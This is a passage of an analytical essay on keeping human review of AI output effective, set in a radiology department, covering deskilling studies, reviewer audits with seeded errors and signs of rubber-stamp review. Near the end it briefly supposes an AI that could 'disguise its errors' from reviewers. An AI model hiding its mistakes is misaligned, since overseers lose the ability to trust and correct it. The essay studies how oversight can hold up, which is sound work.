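Debate could raise *u*. If the department debated all 1,000 scans, the juniors would hear a skilled argument against each of the 850 correct readings. It would be safer to hold debates only when a junior's blind read differs from the AI's. If their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in 65% of those disputes, so the break-even ratio falls from 5.7 to about 1.9. But the judge would still have to settle more than 65% of the disputes correctly to improve accuracy. The individual judges in Carro's experiment reached 57.6%, although on very different questions.

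The department can test any of these aids by measuring juniors' *u* and *r* with and without it. It should also record what happens when the aid is wrong, since a few very convincing mistakes may not show up in an average.

A senior is still needed when the junior can't verify the claimed fault, or when the case for and against a reading depends on knowledge the junior doesn't have. Seniors also need to read a random sample of the scans where the critic found nothing. If the critic and the AI come from the same company or learned from the same data, they may well miss the same fractures, and the junior will have no claim to check.

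## Keeping reviewers skilled as the AI improves

The radiology department's seniors learned their job by reading thousands of scans themselves while someone more experienced corrected them. If the AI now gives its answer before juniors read each scan, they get less of that practice, and the department may have nobody to replace its seniors when they retire.

Law firms have the same problem. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how new lawyers learn by writing memos and rewriting them after a senior colleague has corrected them heavily. If an AI writes the draft, the corrections apply to reasoning that the new lawyer never did.

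A shortage of seniors takes years to appear. Suppose it takes ten years to train a senior, who then works for another 20. A department with 20 seniors loses about one a year. If it hires no juniors for five years because the AI does their work, its number of seniors won't fall for a decade, since the juniors it already has will keep qualifying. Over the next five years it will go from 20 seniors to 15. Hiring more juniors at that point won't help for another ten years.

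Some employers may already be hiring fewer juniors. In fields where AI can do much of the work, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 16% relative to trend after ChatGPT's release, while workers in their 30s and older were unaffected, according to payroll research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors (summarised in International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). A UK study found a similar pattern. Interest rates and other conditions also changed in those years, so AI may not explain the whole decline. The figures are also more relevant to software teams than to hospitals, where the more likely problem is that juniors are present but don't practise.

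### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. The centres introduced such an AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

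Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of nearly 28 years in practice.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the later patients who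 had a colonoscopy without AI may not have been chosen at random.

The results with AI also suggest that something else changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier without it, though the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. Such tools usually raise detection. In a meta-analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites, the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If AI also helped in Poland, something was lowering detection even when doctors used it. The cause could be a change in workload or patients, although doctors who had become less attentive might also do worse with AI.

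If the effect is real, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A change of habit is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less over the image when an AI was marking it. A doctor used to waiting for a mark may search less on a day without the AI. A few sessions without AI might reverse this habit, but the study didn't test that.

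In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less alarming interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool does part of a task reliably, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, the researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating. The study is a good reason to test doctors for deskilling, but it is poor evidence of how much deskilling to expect.

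### Learning with a coding assistant

Juniors may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors can lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI assistance hinders learning, in a randomised trial connected with the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

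The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17, so one of these figures is slightly off. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

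The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
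| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Developers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. But these groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so the high scorers might have learned more than the others however they used it.

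Two later experiments with students found similar effects. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate code but understood it much less well. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but knew less about how it worked, and people who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others.

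The effect doesn't seem to be limited to programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had used the AI did worse and gave up more often once they lost access to it.

### Why some people learn more with AI

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored an average of 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. However, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity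 and learning* (2026), which covers 23 studies of programming, found no significant effect on learning.

Contractor and Reyes gave students the same model and the same 35 minutes as Shen and Tamkin gave developers, so neither the model nor the time limit explains the difference in results. The instructions might explain it. The students knew that their main task was to learn and that their performance would affect their pay, while the developers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. A junior doctor with a queue of scans is in a position more like the developers'.

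How students used the AI seemed to matter as well. Most used it to explain things, and they still scored higher than the control group a week later. The 9% who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session but lost this advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. These students also chose how to use the AI themselves.

The most relevant experiment for staffing studied patent lawyers, because it lasted three months and tested professionals on reviewing. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study, in which the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, and 91 finished. Lawyers with an AI drafting assistant wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

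At the end of the experiment, the lawyers marked up a patent draft without AI. According to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), seniors who had used the AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than other seniors. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors when drafting with AI but showed no average gain when reviewing without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors' scores became more polarized, with more high scores and more low ones.

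In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence". The warning is sensible, but the trial was too small to show that juniors failed to learn. Only 24 juniors did the unaided review, 7 of them in the control group. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.9 standard deviations, twice the size of the seniors' gain, so juniors could have learned as much as seniors without the trial detecting it. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

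If the difference is real, it would fit the coding trial, where years of programming experience didn't protect people because the library was new to all of them. A senior patent lawyer can learn by comparing the AI's draft with the one they would have written, but a junior may not know enough to judge the draft.

### What chess computers taught

*Training with AI*, by Gaessler and Piezunka, compares chess players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, where they were hard to get until after 1989. Western players improved when they could practise against the computers, and Soviet players caught up somewhat when they got them too. Early chess computers were more useful opponents for someone playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black, which makes it more likely that the computers caused the improvement.

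Only chess players weaker than the computers available at the time improved by training with them. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, which summarises a published study of more than 20,000 players, says that weaker players and those with few people to practise with gained most. But players who trained with computers became worse at exploiting human mistakes, because the computers didn't make the careless blunders that people do.

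These players still had to choose every move themselves, because the computer was only their opponent. An AI that reads a scan before the doctor does is more like an engine that chooses the player's move. The chess study is good evidence that a stronger machine can train people, but only if they keep doing the task.

It also suggests two limits for the radiology department. An AI that is right on 85% of scans may help a junior who is right on 75% improve, but it probably can't bring them up to a senior's 92%. For that, they need a senior or the results of later tests. The training cases should also include scans the AI misread, because juniors need to see its mistakes to learn where it goes wrong, just as chess players need to see human blunders.

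### Attempt first, then compare

The safest way for a junior to learn from the AI is probably to read the scan, record an answer and only then see the AI's. The junior then practises the whole task and sees where the two answers differ. If the AI answers first, the junior practises only agreeing or disagreeing with it. None of the experiments above compared these two orders, so this is an inference from who did the thinking in each case.

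Using AI early isn't always harmful. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better later, even without it. If the AI helped them understand the material and they then did the legal reasoning themselves, the trial's result would match Contractor and Reyes's results. A junior doctor could ask an AI to explain a rare disease before reading scans for it.

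The department already has a staffing design that gives juniors this practice. When the AI and a junior read separately and a senior settles their disagreements, the junior makes 1,000 unaided readings per 1,000 scans. The junior makes none in the design where they see the AI's answer and escalate doubts. Separate reading takes ten more senior hours per 1,000 scans, but it also trains the juniors, provided they find out what the senior decided.

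Junior reviewers shouldn't assume the AI is right when they disagree with it. If its errors are unrelated to the junior's, a junior who always took the AI's answer as the correction would learn the wrong lesson from about a third of their disagreements. Biopsies and follow-up scans are the best corrections where they exist, and a senior's explanation is the next best.

### Checking each reviewer

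Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure performance with and without it. Another letter to the same journal, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, recommends regular sessions without AI for trainees. If the AI improves detection, switching it off could disadvantage patients. With scans, the department can avoid this by hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded their own. That is harder in a colonoscopy because the doctor has to find the adenoma while the instrument is inside the patient.

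Someone has to check that reviewers don't use AI during unaided sessions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings.

Supervised tests can also help identify juniors who are becoming seniors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that doesn't prevent AI use. Signs of using AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that prohibit AI. The paper's explanation is that the contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a department can't use AI-assisted work to tell the two groups apart.

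Showing that one doctor has become worse takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 86%, the department would need more than 400 unaided readings before the fall and as many after it. The Polish study had an average of 76 colonoscopies without AI per doctor across both periods. Pooling several doctors' results would show sooner whether the group is losing skill, but not which doctors are.

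Unaided tests don't show how well someone reviews, so the department also needs each reviewer's correction rate *r* and false override rate *u*. Seeded errors are a practical way to measure *r*. The department takes old scans with a confirmed diagnosis on which the AI was wrong, and mixes them into the normal queue. The software marks them as tests, so they never enter a patient's record, and shows the reviewer the right answer afterwards.

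Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points in either direction. The reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anything from 46% to 74%. That is enough to distinguish them from the junior in the running example, who corrects 30% of errors, but not from the senior, who corrects 70%. If they review 50 seeded errors every three months, the margin for the whole year falls to about 7 points.

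The false override rate, *u*, needs a more precise estimate than *r* does. When the AI is 85% accurate, an error of 2.4 points in *u* changes the predicted final accuracy by about 2 points, as much as an error of 14 points in *r*. For a reviewer who changes 3% of correct readings, reducing the margin of error in *u* to 2.4 points takes about 200 readings known to be correct.

Seeding too many errors would make reviewers more careful than usual. If the AI is 85% accurate, adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 scans raises the share of wrong readings only from 15% to 19%, but if it is 97% accurate, the share rises from 3% to nearly 8%. Spreading the same 50 errors over 5,000 scans would raise it from 3% to 4%. So as the AI improves, the audit is needed more and also takes longer.

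### Signs that review has become a formality

Between audits, a department or software team can look for these signs that people are approving work without really checking it:

- Reviewers take as long over easy cases as over hard ones, or speed up whenever the queue grows.
- They approve scans without opening earlier images, or code without opening the changed files.
- They override or escalate far fewer cases than the AI is known to get wrong.
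- Their written reasons repeat the AI's explanation.
- Seeded errors go through, and nobody can say what they checked.

The share of cases that reviewers override is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of review quality. In the running example, the junior and the senior both override 13% of scans, but the junior's overrides lower accuracy while the senior's raise it. A very low rate can show that reviewers are leaving most of the AI's errors uncorrected. If the AI reads 1,000 scans with 85% accuracy and reviewers override only 2% of its readings, they can fix at most 20 of its 150 errors.

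### When the AI passes the seniors too

Eventually the AI may be more accurate than everyone in the department. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of diagnosis published in *Science* in October. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

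In an earlier version of the study, described in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 doctors in that comparison scored 19.9%, but could not use search engines or textbooks or ask colleagues. The newer study addressed one objection to that comparison by allowing reference materials. These may have helped, but the doctors still remained far behind the AI.

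The physicians were generalists, so the study doesn't show how the AI compares with specialists, such as a haematologist on blood diseases or a neurologist on brain disorders. A generalist would call a specialist about many of the very hard cases, and some specialists may still outperform the AI in their own field. But a hospital has to know which specialist to call, and working that out is part of the diagnosis, so the fairest comparison would be with a generalist who can refer the patient to any specialist. The lack of specialists matters less for ordinary emergencies, where the AI led by 33 points, because these cases are closer to a generalist's normal work.

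A simulated case also leaves out much of the job, such as examining a frightened patient, noticing that they are hiding something, or waiting two days for a test. This limits what the study shows about running a clinic, but it hardly weakens the finding about diagnosing patients from the information supplied.

Senior review can still help after the AI becomes more accurate than the seniors. The senior in the running example is right on 92% of scans when working alone. If the AI improves to 94%, the senior counts as a junior reviewer, but at the same correction and false override rates, their review still raises accuracy to 95.4%. By the break-even condition, review stops helping only when the AI is about 96% accurate. The department should therefore decide whether to keep senior review based on *r* and *u*, measured with the new AI, rather than on when the AI first beats its best doctor on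 a test.

### Redesigning review or dropping it

If the AI were 97% accurate, the same senior would spend 50 hours checking every 1,000 scans, and about eight fewer would end up correct than if nobody had checked them. The sign-off would also suggest to patients that a doctor is protecting them from the AI's errors, and it would give the hospital someone to blame for those that remain. These are strong reasons to end routine sign-off. Chess players reached a similar point with engines once the human contribution to results became too small to measure reliably.

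One alternative is to order more tests when the AI and the senior reviewer disagree, instead of deciding who is right. Suppose the 97% AI and the 92% senior read 1,000 scans separately, each scan has two possible answers and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on about 105 scans. The AI is right on 74% of these, so letting the senior decide would lower accuracy. But the disputed scans include about 28 of the AI's 30 errors. If another scan or a biopsy could settle them reliably, nearly all the errors would be caught.

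That result depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If the senior also makes 15 of the AI's 30 errors, the two disagree on 80 scans and the extra tests find only the other 15. The department would still pay for 50 senior hours, and some tests carry risks. This design is therefore worth considering for dangerous diseases with a safe follow-up test, but probably not for minor fractures. A second AI that makes different mistakes might do the senior's part for much less money.

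People can also contribute without approving each reading. Doctors can ask patients about things that aren't in the record and about which risks they are willing to take. Someone has to decide how to balance false alarms against missed cancers, and investigate any change in the AI's behavior after an update. The EU's AI Act allows this kind of oversight.

Dropping human review altogether would be riskier. An AI with high average accuracy could still cause rare disasters or disguise its errors, although reviewers can only protect against these if they can recognise them. The department also needs people who can read scans when the system is down and check whether the AI is still as accurate as when they tested it.

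Doctors who are right on 92% of scans will find it difficult to check an AI that is right on 97%, because they will be the ones who are wrong in most of their disagreements with it. The department has to settle these disagreements using later evidence about the patient. Suppose it also takes 100 random scans with confirmed diagnoses and investigates if the AI got seven or more wrong. If the AI's accuracy had fallen to 90%, the department would notice about 88% of the time. If it were still 97%, the department would investigate unnecessarily about 3% of the time.

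To stay in practice, six seniors could each read 20 scans a week without seeing the AI's answers. At three minutes a scan, this would take each senior an hour a week and produce about 6,000 readings a year in total. Juniors could read the same scans and discuss any disagreements with the seniors. None of the studies above shows whether an hour a week is enough to maintain a senior's skill, let alone to bring a junior up to senior level, so the department would have to keep testing both groups and increase the hours if their unaided accuracy fell.
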